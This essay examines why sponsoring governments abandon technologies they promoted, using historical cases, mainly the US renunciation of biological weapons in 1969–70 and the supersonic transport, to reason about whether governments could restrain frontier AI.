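# When governments abandon technologies they promoted, and what it implies for frontier AI

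## How governments promote a technology, and what abandoning one means

Governments promote new technologies when they pay for them, order them, license them on favourable terms or champion them in public. A government that does any of these things is a sponsoring state. Abandonment is a sponsoring state's decision to end its programme for a technology or its use of it, before or after it enters service. Over the past century, sponsoring states have abandoned germ weapons, airships, a supersonic airliner, several kinds of reactor and a reusable spacecraft. Many observers nonetheless hold some version of promotion pessimism, the view that governments will not stop a technology they promote, even when they know it is dangerous.

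The question matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because nobody can yet reliably estimate its risk from test results, and because, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, governments may get no reliable warning before they lose the ability to restrain it. If promotion pessimism is right, governments will keep backing frontier AI whatever the evidence of danger. If it is wrong, it matters a good deal what allowed earlier sponsors to stop.

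### Why a sponsor might never stop

Pessimists argue first that contracts and jobs make a programme hard to cancel. Linda Cohen, an economist who studied six American technology programmes with Roger Noll of Stanford, described the politics to Michaud in the interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. Subcontractors all over the country worked on one demonstration reactor, which gave many members of Congress a reason to defend it. Small projects do not survive for long, Cohen said, so researchers who want stable funding make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right."

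Timing makes this worse. According to an article in The American Prospect, Cohen and Noll argue that questions about costs and benefits carry most weight before a programme begins, when its jobs are only potential. Once it is running, closing it takes wages from actual people. Even at the early stage, political support can get a bad project funded. The economist Robert Haveman reviewed the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal scheme in the American South, and concluded that it would return at most 30 cents of benefit per dollar of cost. Congress funded it anyway, which a San José State University account attributes to two Mississippi politicians, John Stennis and Jamie Whitten, who held the committee posts that controlled the builders' budget.

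Agencies are another obstacle. *A theory of termination in the policy process* (DeLeon, 1977) gives six reasons why government organisations and policies last so long, and argues that scholars had neglected termination because ending a programme is unpleasant and politically difficult. According to Lewis (2002), the US federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. Private firms then plan on the policy continuing. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center in an interview that policies endure when they create supporters with a stake in them, prompt investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken their opponents. Barnett expects AI to follow this pattern, as economies come to depend on it, investors build data centres on the assumption of further progress, and AI companies lobby against restraint.

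Prestige is harder to argue against than jobs as a reason for funding a technology, because a poor return on investment does not refute it. Most American space programmes began for the sake of national standing in a contest with the Soviet Union, as Cohen told Michaud, and no private company could have sold national standing to a citizen.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a strong statement of promotion pessimism from a nuclear industry executive, who said that no administration would abort a $200 billion national investment in nuclear energy. He advised the industry to take advantage of this by starting to build plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licences, he said, there would be a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground.

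### Sunk costs

The executive was relying on sunk costs, which are money, effort or time that a sponsor has already spent and cannot recover, whatever it decides next. Sunk costs are not a reason to spend more, but people treat them as one. In November 1981, with $1.1 billion already invested in the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued that ending the project would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars."

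Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk cost effect on college students. They asked one group to imagine running an aircraft company that had finished 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. Another firm then began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% to finish its plane. A second group had to decide whether to spend the same $1 million against the same competitor, but their company had spent nothing on the plane so far, and 50 out of 60 said no. In a follow-up, students whose imaginary company had already spent the money rated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among students whose company had not.

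Students' answers to questionnaires are weak evidence of how cabinets decide, and Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators who defended the waterway may have had other motives. They add that the senators still chose to make the sunk-cost argument in public, apparently because they thought it more persuasive than the alternatives. That seems right, and it is probably the more important point for governments, because politicians can benefit from voters' sunk-cost reasoning without sharing it.

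### The race argument

The race argument is that a state must continue with a technology because a rival will gain if it stops. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on AI development because, he said, "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

The most general form of the argument is what *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "military–economic adaptationism", a mechanism by which actors that adopt technologies that raise productivity and power survive and expand, while actors that resist them lose influence or disappear. If this is true, any one sponsor's doubts hardly matter, because states that act on such doubts are displaced by those that don't.

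But the argument rests on the assumption that winning is worth the risk of racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) do not assume this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance, or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would strike both states. A cruder calculation than theirs shows the logic. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, that a pause by both states is worth 0, and that one state is sure to win if the race goes ahead. That state's expected value from racing is 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm of a catastrophe. If that harm is more than about 5.7 times the value of a safe win, even the state that is sure to win does better when both pause.

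Their full model adds the capability gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Both states race when they are nearly level and each fears the other more than it fears catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. In some intermediate cases, each would rather pause together than race together, but neither trusts the other to pause.

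So the race argument depends on how large the US lead is, which people can dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could slow its frontier research without losing its lead, because its real advantage is having roughly nine times China's computing power, while its research lead is only a few months.

### Governments do end things

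Promotion pessimism does not always hold. Lewis calls the immortality of government agencies a misperception that arose partly because scholars had largely ignored widespread cases of termination, particularly those that followed a change in the parties and ideologies in control of Congress and the White House. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1982) had already listed cost, inefficiency and political ideology as the three rationales for ending a programme, and judged that ideology appeared to matter most.

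*Political Learning from Rare Events*, a statistical study of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, found that an agency's risk of termination does not simply decline with age, contrary to an old rule of thumb. It suggests this is because politicians end an agency only after they have had time to learn about it. Surprisingly, its model also predicts that if closing an agency is itself expensive, politicians are least likely to do it when the deficit is high.

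These studies cover agencies and programmes, though, and a state can close an agency while keeping its technology. They show that sponsors can end their support, but provide much less evidence about whether danger makes them do so.

### Four exits

Some apparent endings are only transfers. Lewis notes that when Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the remaining functions. A paper by Krause, Yi and Feiock for APPAM's conference panel *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination* defines termination more strictly, as the intentional ending of a government function, policy or programme. By that definition, moving a technology from one department to another does not count as termination.

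There are four exits to distinguish.

| Exit | What the sponsor does | Who can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation before use | Ends development before the technology enters service | The executive, by dropping the project; the legislature, by refusing money | The American supersonic airliner |
| Retirement after use | Withdraws a working technology from service | The executive; the legislature, through the budget | The Space Shuttle |
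| Renunciation | Declares a lasting policy and gives up existing stocks or plants | The executive, by declaration; the legislature, where a law or treaty is to bind later governments | US biological weapons |
| Phase-out | Ends use over a period of years, by law or government policy | The legislature or the executive; voters, where a country holds referendums | Civilian nuclear power |

Cancellation is usually the easiest of these politically, since it disappoints contractors but no users depend on the technology yet. After a retirement, people who relied on the technology need another way to do the job. A phase-out gives them time to find one, and gives later governments time to reverse the decision. The categories can overlap. For example, a phase-out that closes every plant under a permanent ban is also a renunciation.

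How long a decision lasts depends partly on who makes it. An executive can act quickly and alone, and can reverse itself just as quickly. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's AI models for a couple of weeks, because no AI-specific safety law existed. This suspension fell far short of abandonment, but it shows how much an executive can do with a law written for another purpose.

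Legislatures move more slowly, but they control the money, and a statute stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Voters can decide directly in countries that hold binding referendums. Elsewhere they act by changing who governs, the route to termination that Lewis stresses.

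### When a sponsor stops

The same comparison lies behind all four exits. A sponsor continues if

V − S > C + wH

and otherwise it has reason to stop. V is what the technology is worth to the sponsor. That is broader than profit. Cohen and Noll (1991), in *The politics of commercial R&D programs*, point out that public decisions would normally count benefits to parties other than the innovating firm, such as its customers and even the competitors who copy it. V also includes security, prestige and, realistically, jobs in the districts of powerful legislators.

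S is the value of the best substitute, where a substitute is another way to do the job the sponsor wanted the technology for. The left side of the rule is therefore what the sponsor would give up by switching. If no substitute exists, S is zero and the sponsor would give up all of V.

C is the remaining extra cost of continuing, compared with switching. It excludes money already spent. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to exclude sunk costs and consider only decisions still to be made. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) gave US agencies the same instruction and also told them to compare alternatives, including doing nothing. A large bill for dismantling plants makes C smaller, because the sponsor avoids or postpones that bill by continuing.

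H is the expected harm that stopping would prevent, calculated as the probability of damage multiplied by its size. The weight w is how much the sponsor cares about that harm. A government that expects the damage to fall on foreigners, or on its successors, may give it a weight close to zero. An election can suddenly raise w without any new evidence about the technology. This is one possible interpretation of DeLeon's finding about ideology.

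In an invented example, the technology's value is V = 10, the substitute's value is S = 9, and the remaining cost is C = 0.5. Although the technology is valuable, switching to the substitute loses only 1. Subtracting the remaining cost leaves 0.5, so any weighted harm above 0.5 ends the programme. If the substitute is poor, with S = 2 and everything else unchanged, switching loses 8, and the weighted harm must exceed 7.5 to end the programme.

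Suppose the expected harm is 6 in both cases. A careless government that gives the harm a weight of only 0.1 counts it as 0.6, yet abandons the technology because it has a good substitute. A conscientious government that counts the full 6 keeps the technology because its substitute is poor. The two governments differ only in the weight they give the harm and the substitute available to them.

The pressures that pessimists describe fit into the same sum. A sponsor that has already spent 3, and counts stopping as losing that 3, behaves as if V were 13. In the example with the good substitute, this raises the weighted harm needed to end the programme from 0.5 to 3.5. The race argument also raises V, by adding the value of keeping a rival from getting ahead. If the substitute would counter the rival equally well, S rises too, and the argument strengthens the case for the technology less. The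 race argument can also lower H, because stopping at home prevents little harm if the rival would cause the same harm anyway.

The rule organises the evidence but does not measure it. No government publishes its w, and *The Green Book 2026* says that impacts on national security generally cannot be expressed in money, so for a weapon even V is a matter of judgement. The rule also treats the sponsor as a single decision-maker, although a president and a legislature may value the same programme very differently. It is also easy to abuse in hindsight, because anyone can explain any abandonment by supposing that w was large. Evidence about w has to come from something other than the outcome, such as what officials wrote about the danger before they decided, or whether they had kept the programme going for years while knowing about the same danger.

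## Low military value: the United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced germ warfare in all its forms, confined the military's biological research to defence, and asked for plans to dispose of the existing weapons. The United States had by then spent about 25 years developing biological weapons. The government has since declassified many of the papers and minutes from the discussions before the decision, so readers can compare officials' private reasons with Nixon's public ones.

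### The arsenal and its doctrine

The arsenal contained lethal agents, incapacitating agents (intended to make people ill without killing most of them) and agents for destroying crops. The lethal stock was small. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, describes an inventory from July 1970 that included 220 pounds of anthrax. The stock of crop agents was larger. All the agents decayed in storage, so the United States had to keep replacing them. National Security Council staff gave the example of replacing 16 tons of wheat rust a year, at a cost of $800,000.

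The ability to make biological weapons probably mattered more than the existing stocks. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), told Nixon that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days.

The weapons' purpose was less clear. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* records a White House aide reminding President Eisenhower's advisers that the policy of 1950 had allowed gas warfare only in retaliation. Since 1956 the United States had been ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective, if the president agreed. Budget officials doubted that this policy was serious, and *Memorandum From Smith (S/P) to Herter* reports their concern that research on the weapons cost too much if the country did not plan to use them. By 1969 the United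 States had renounced the first use of lethal germs but reserved the option to use incapacitating ones first, and the National Security Council's staff could find no coherent national policy on either.

### How the review began

In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test range in Utah, after a nerve agent test. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified documents with his own commentary, counts these deaths among the causes of Nixon's review. He also lists the use of tear gas in Vietnam, the exposure of soldiers to nerve agent on Okinawa, and efforts at the United Nations to outlaw chemical and biological weapons. He judges that the reasons for the review were "largely political, not pragmatic."

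Both accidents on this list involved chemicals, as did the controversy over Vietnam. If fear of accidents had decided the outcome, the United States would probably have given up its chemical programme first.

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. On 28 May Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He told the agencies to examine the threat from other countries, the circumstances in which the United States might use such weapons, and the effect of American policy on allies and arms control.

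Congress acted before the answer came. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire proposed an amendment, which Laird supported in August, and it became law in November. According to Mauroni, the law cut off money for moving lethal agents around the United States or testing them in the open air, unless officials certified that national security required it. It also stopped the purchase of delivery systems designed specifically for chemical or biological agents.

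The Pentagon was slow to contribute to the review. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an annotated list of the documents, shows two officials warning Kissinger about the delay, after which he moved the deadline from September to October. When the department's views arrived, they contradicted each other. On 17 October, Wheeler sent Laird a paper in which the Joint Chiefs opposed any promise not to use the weapons first and called for vigorous research to keep both offensive and defensive capabilities. Laird's own office recommended biological research for defence only. This split mattered because Laird, the politician in charge of the weapons, was also the most senior person arguing against them.

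Scientists pushed in the same direction as Laird. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stocks and build no new ones. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger endorsing these recommendations. He also wanted extensive publicity for any decision to stop, to counter what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Wampler recounts that, outside government, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, a former colleague, studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

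### The case for keeping the weapons

The review's final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the Council on 10 November. It gave the president four options: keep a full biological capability, keep only incapacitating weapons, keep only offensive and defensive research, or keep only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs preferred the last.

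Wheeler argued for a full capability at the Council meeting on 18 November, according to minutes that Mauroni reprints. He said the programme's main value was deterrence, and that if deterrence failed, the United States would at least have a modest ability to retaliate. Agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, he said, and Pine Bluff would take two to three years to reopen if it were closed. He also said the United States had difficulty verifying what its enemies possessed, so it could face an attack and be unable to respond in kind, which the Joint Chiefs thought would be a catastrophe.

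Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs at a preparatory meeting on 30 October, had argued that if a treaty strictly limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. He also said incapacitating germs might help in invading an island, where one agent would give the defenders a high fever within two to four days and keep them ill for a week or more. Finally, he doubted that research could be purely defensive, since testing a defence requires something to test it against.

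Nobody at the November meeting argued that stopping would waste the money already spent, although the programme was about 25 years old. The programme was too small to have built the kind of national constituency that Linda Cohen described for large demonstration projects.

### The case against

Deterrence by retaliation in kind only works if the victim can notice the attack, identify the attacker and deliver a counterattack that takes effect while the war is still going on. Each of these steps was difficult with biological weapons. Laird had conceded in August that the United States could not always tell where a biological attack had come from. DuBridge told the National Security Council that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. The Council's staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility", and that retaliating with them would probably achieve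 no military objective.

The case for using an incapacitating agent in an island invasion was little stronger. Vannoy admitted that the agent would cause some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and people who were already ill. Kissinger told the Council that the existing incapacitant was "lethal to anyone without two nurses." Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, noted that there was little data on how well the weapons would work, even on an island.

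Nuclear weapons were the obvious substitute. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked why the United States would need germs in a war where it was also using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

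Mauroni thinks the nuclear argument is popular but insufficient. He asks whether the United States would automatically escalate to nuclear war if an enemy used germs against American troops and it could not respond in kind. This is a fair objection to relying on nuclear threats alone, but a weaker argument for keeping biological weapons, because a reply that took weeks to work would not have given the president much of an alternative. The United States also had conventional forces, and Wheeler himself named a massive conventional response as an option after a biological attack.

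The argument for keeping up with a rival was also unusually weak here, because matching the Soviet biological programme would not have protected anyone. The Council's staff wrote that the United States could do little about a secret attack on its population beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices, and a defensive research programme could cover both. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor, which would normally strengthen the case for keeping up, but even assuming the worst about Soviet intentions added very little to the value of an American biological arsenal.

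Later in the same meeting, Wheeler gave ground. He told Nixon, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]", and said the Joint Chiefs wanted a minimal programme aimed at defence. These remarks suggest that he did not expect to need biological weapons.

The weapons were dangerous and technically successful despite their low military value. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against civilians, and another official reported experiments indicating that they would work extremely well in any air-conditioned building. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, places Nixon's decision just when the programme had finally reached fruition. The uselessness explanation therefore needs careful wording here, because the United States had learned how to spread disease but had not found a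 military task for which it preferred disease to other means.

### What Nixon said in public

When Nixon announced the decision, he instead emphasized the dangers of biological weapons. He began by saying that they have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." He said they might produce global epidemics and damage the health of future generations, and that he had "therefore" decided to renounce them.

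Before Nixon gave this reason, the National Security Council staff had described biological agents as "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even to a large target area. The staff listed this among the reasons the weapons had little military use, since a commander gains little from a weapon if he cannot predict whom it will hit. The same property therefore supports both the hazard explanation and the uselessness explanation, and we cannot tell from Nixon's wording which one moved him.

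The private discussions are more informative. On 18 November DuBridge said that scientists did not know how the agents would spread and were unsure about possible epidemics. This is good evidence that the danger was part of the advice. But he said it while arguing that the value of biological retaliation was unclear, and nobody at the meeting mentioned future generations. The Council's staff did not cite any newly discovered danger in their summary either. Sponsors had known from the beginning that disease spreads, and had carried on anyway. If the hazard carried more weight in 1969 than before, the reason must have been something other than new evidence about it.

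Public opinion is the most likely candidate. Laird complained to the Council that the review lacked a plan for handling the public and Congress. Nixon agreed that "the public relations aspect is very important" and asked for a positive statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff the day after the announcement to stress that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such things. Nixon also thought the decision would give the liberals on his own staff something to think about.

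The administration also gave up biological weapons to protect the weapons it wanted to keep. Laird warned that people who opposed biological warfare also attacked chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. Nixon's formal decision therefore began by instructing officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to speak instead of a "chemical warfare program" and a "biological research program." The decision also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons let the administration make a substantial concession to its critics without changing how it fought the war.

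The documentary evidence is weaker for another motive sometimes attributed to Nixon's advisers, that of discouraging poorer states from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. The motive is plausible, since a nuclear power has little to gain from making such weapons respectable. Officials at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the Council's staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents. But neither group concluded that American restraint would keep other countries from acquiring these weapons. Two officials made a version of that argument about toxins a few months later.

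Some of the motives may never have been written down. Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. Committee minutes also tend to record reasons that sound hard-headed, so they may understate any moral discomfort among those present. Nixon did, however, open the November meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant.

### Why chemical weapons survived

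The same people reviewed chemical weapons at the same meetings and decided to keep them. This makes the case more useful than most, because the president, the advisers and the political climate were the same for both decisions. The table compares the two kinds of weapon, mostly as the National Security Council staff described them.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Days, or perhaps two weeks | Very short |
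| Amount needed | A small amount can infect hundreds of square miles | Large quantities on the target |
| Protection for troops | Easier | Harder, because troops need bulky clothing as well as masks |
| Most likely use | Against whole populations | On the battlefield |
| US stock | Lethal agents measured in pounds | About 30,000 tons, of which 13,000 were mustard gas |
| Effect of retaliating in kind | Comes too late to achieve much | Forces the attacker's troops to wear protective gear too |
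| Decision in November 1969 | Renounce, and dispose of stocks | Keep for deterrence and retaliation, with no first use |

The last two differences mattered most. An army that fights in masks and heavy clothing moves slowly and tires quickly. If only one side has chemical weapons, only the other side suffers this handicap. Wheeler and Laird both believed that the ability to impose it in return stopped an enemy from using gas. As evidence, they cited Italy's use of gas in Africa and Egypt's in Yemen, both against people who could not retaliate in kind.

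This argument was open to challenge. Some officials held that nuclear weapons made chemical ones unnecessary too, and that a nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no gas to fall back on. The Council's staff asked how likely a war was in which both sides used gas but neither used nuclear weapons. They also observed that existing stocks were large enough to attract criticism but too small for an effective capability. But the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense agreed that nuclear weapons were an inadequate substitute for chemical ones, and Nixon sided with them, so the review relied on the military's own judgment of military value.

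Chemical weapons also had the worse record of recent accidents and caused most of the political trouble. A sponsor that put great weight on visible harm would have been more likely to give up chemical weapons than biological ones. The comparison is imperfect, because a nerve gas leak is a local disaster while an epidemic might not stay local, and a president could reasonably fear an epidemic more. But it shows that public anger and known accidents were not enough to end a programme that the armed forces wanted.

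Nixon ended the offensive biological programme but kept the chemical one; Wampler is mistaken in saying that he ended both. Nixon's decision memorandum states that the chemical programme was meant to deter other nations and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He did extend the existing promise against first use to incapacitating chemicals. The United States kept its chemical arsenal for another two decades. Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production, and George H. W. Bush then cancelled the offensive programme in anticipation of a global treaty.

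### Closing the toxin loophole

The November decision did not make clear how it applied to toxins. These are poisons that living organisms produce, such as botulinum, which comes from bacteria, and a paralysing poison found in shellfish. Their origin is biological, but they resemble nerve gas in that they do not reproduce or pass from one person to another. Officials disagreed about which policy covered them, and The New York Times reported the disagreement. On 31 December 1969 Kissinger ordered a second review.

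The American toxin stockpile was tiny, with less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins in bulk and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, plus some obsolete poison bullets that the government already planned to destroy. At a meeting on 29 January 1970, McRae argued that toxins would be useful mainly to whoever struck first, since masks protect against them fairly well. Kissinger pointed out that the United States had already renounced first use of chemical weapons, and that an enemy who attacked with toxins would presumably have masks.

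The officials considered three options:

- **Option I** would let the United States develop and stockpile toxins however it made them.
- **Option II** would ban toxins that it grew biologically, but allow those that it learned to make by chemical synthesis.
- **Option III** would ban both, and permit only defensive research.

Under Option I, the United States would have needed biological production plants to make toxins, and McRae warned that this would indirectly bring back biological production. Under Option II, the legality of a toxin weapon would have depended entirely on how the toxin was made, since a synthetic toxin is the same substance as a natural one. Kissinger's staff also foresaw that a country could produce toxins biologically and claim to have synthesised them.

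The Joint Chiefs favoured Option I. DuBridge, the Pentagon's civilian leaders and Kissinger favoured Option II. Kissinger doubted that toxins had much military use, but he wrote to Nixon that if the United States gave up one chemical weapon voluntarily, critics would ask why it did not give up all of them. The State Department, the arms control agency and the United States Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, preferred Option III. Elliot Richardson of the State Department and Gerard Smith of the arms control agency argued that keeping toxins would weaken the effect of the November announcement and might encourage other countries' interest in them. An official at the January meeting had said of the public relations problem that "although toxins are chemical, they are biological in the public mind."

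Nixon chose Option III, against Kissinger's advice. Mauroni reprints Kissinger's memorandum, on which someone wrote "Option III" above the president's initials. The White House announced the policy on 14 February, and a formal directive followed on 20 February.

The toxin decision is some of the best evidence about how much the hazard mattered. Nixon gave up toxins even though they cannot cause an epidemic, which was the central danger in his November statement. Like germs, toxins had little military value and a bad public image, and they could embarrass a president who had just presented himself as a peacemaker. The episode also suggests that a public renunciation can create pressure to extend it. Advocates of restraint had to justify stopping in November, but by February the burden had shifted to the advocates of toxins, who had to show that their programme would not make the president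 look insincere.

### Destroying the stocks

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the biological agents and toxins and the weapons built to carry them. The Pentagon also intended to cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and hand over the Pine Bluff plant and its laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Nixon had suggested at the November meeting that moving some of the work to that department would reassure the scientists. In 1971 the Pine Bluff plant became a national centre for research on toxic substances.

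The United States carried out most of the destruction in 1971 and 1972. Giving up the plant probably did more than burning the agents to make the decision last, because a later president who changed his mind would have faced the two-to-three-year delay that Wheeler had warned about. The decision still allowed research into offensive uses of germs where this was necessary to work out what defences were needed, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether research goes beyond that purpose. According to Wampler, a Senate committee found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small collection of agents without authorisation, including 100 grams of anthrax.

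### From a national decision to a treaty

The treaty that grew out of this episode began as a draft convention that Britain presented in Geneva in August 1969. It would ban biological warfare separately from chemical warfare, and mainly for that reason it attracted little support at first. The draft relied on investigations under United Nations auspices after a complaint, with no system of on-site inspection. Vannoy told his colleagues that without inspections the United States could not determine whether another country could produce biological weapons.

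Ordinarily this would have been a strong reason to refuse, because American officials generally insisted on verification before they would give up a weapon by treaty. Kissinger told the president in a briefing paper that nobody was arguing for the British draft as it stood. But the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. Since it had confined itself to defensive research, accepting the British draft would mean giving up very little that it still wanted. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the directive that carried out the November decision, Kissinger committed the United States to the principles of the draft and told officials to submit the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Senate. The United States had signed the Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but had never ratified it.

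The result was the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of biological weapons. The United States and more than 100 other countries signed it in 1972. The administration had intended its 1969 announcement to ease ratification in the Senate, but the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents notes that the Senate ratified neither treaty during Nixon's first term. The Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union, which also signed it, secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

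## Loss of a budget vote: the American supersonic transport, 1971

Nixon chose to end the biological weapons programme, but he tried hard to keep the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. In March 1971 both houses of Congress ended the project by refusing to keep funding two prototypes at Boeing. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars, and no American SST had flown.

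### Why Kennedy committed public money

Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to jointly build the Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and the Soviet Union was working on one too. On 4 June 1963 Pan American World Airways announced that it had ordered six Concordes. President Kennedy was furious that the airline had not waited for him, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. The next day he announced that the government would work with private industry to develop a better aircraft. HistoryNet reports that he said in private, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle."

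Prestige was a large part of the case for the SST. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the programme quotes Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), warning that without one the United States would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world." Officials also wanted to protect exports and jobs in an industry that American firms dominated. But George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, cabled that it was a matter of "supreme unimportance" whether Americans could fly to Paris in two hours or six.

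The commercial case was weak from the start. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of scientists' part in the debate, recounts that Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that an SST programme had no economic justification. Private firms were therefore unlikely to build the aircraft alone. Under Kennedy's plan, manufacturers would pay 25% of the development costs and the government would pay the rest, up to $750 million. By the time the government picked Boeing's design in December 1966, taxpayers had put in more than $300 million and industry about $75 million.

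Kennedy also told Congress that redirecting or ending the programme might be justified if engineers could not overcome technical problems, the economics were poor, or sonic booms disturbed the public too much. The conditions were sensible, but nobody was obliged to act on them.

### The aircraft outgrows its specification

The American SST was to carry 298 passengers, more than twice the Concorde's load, and fly considerably faster, at about 1,800 miles per hour. At that speed friction with the air would overheat aluminium, so Boeing had to use titanium, which costs more and is harder to work. Two advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, had recommended in December 1963 that the United States stop trying to match the Concorde's timetable. They thought a better aircraft could still capture most of the market if it arrived two or three years later.

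Boeing won the contract with a swing wing, which would extend for take-off and landing and fold back for supersonic flight. The machinery to hold and move the wing turned out to be too heavy. Extra weight matters more in an SST than in most aircraft because payload is such a small share of the total. Kennedy's specification allowed 35,000 pounds of payload in an aircraft of 350,000 pounds, so additional structural weight equal to 5% of the total would halve the payload.

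In 1968 Boeing replaced its swing-wing design with a fixed wing. The FAA could then accept a less economical aircraft of the original size or a larger and louder one, or cancel the program. It chose the larger aircraft. An unnamed official told The New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

| | Kennedy's objective, 1963 | Boeing's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
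| Sonic boom while cruising | Below 1.5 pounds per square foot | 2 pounds per square foot |
| Sonic boom while accelerating | Below 2 pounds per square foot | 3.5 pounds per square foot |
| Engine noise | No greater than existing international jets | Far greater to the side of the runway |

The engine noise was partly a choice too. Pratt and Whitney had offered a relatively quiet engine, but the FAA picked a louder one from General Electric when designers were trying to save every pound.

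### The booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound continuously drags a shock wave, called a sonic boom, along a strip of ground tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom by the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal predicted that the public would accept booms of 1 pound, and compared booms of 2.5 pounds to close thunder or an explosion.

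In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms by sending military aircraft over Oklahoma City to make eight booms a day for about half a year. It had picked a city friendly to aviation, where one in four jobs was in aircraft manufacturing and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate the tests, according to Slate (2014), though the FAA had not asked residents or elected officials. The first week brought 655 complaints. By the end, more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed for damage such as broken glass and plaster, for which the government paid $218,000.

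Interviewers also questioned almost 3,000 residents three times each. In the last round 73% said they could learn to live with the booms, but more than a quarter said they could not, even though the city depended on aviation and the test booms averaged only 1.3 pounds per square foot, well below what Boeing's aircraft would produce. The FAA could call this a success, and in 1968 the programme's director still expected people to accept booms as they had accepted the side effects of other transport.

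### The advice that the White House withheld

Nixon ordered two reviews of the SST when he took office in 1969. For the first, a committee of senior officials from across the government divided the work among panels. One panel doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets. Another found that a very high percentage of people under the flight path would consider the sonic booms intolerable. A third thought that the Concorde, the original reason for hurrying, might not be viable because of its noise and operating costs. The second review, by outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support.

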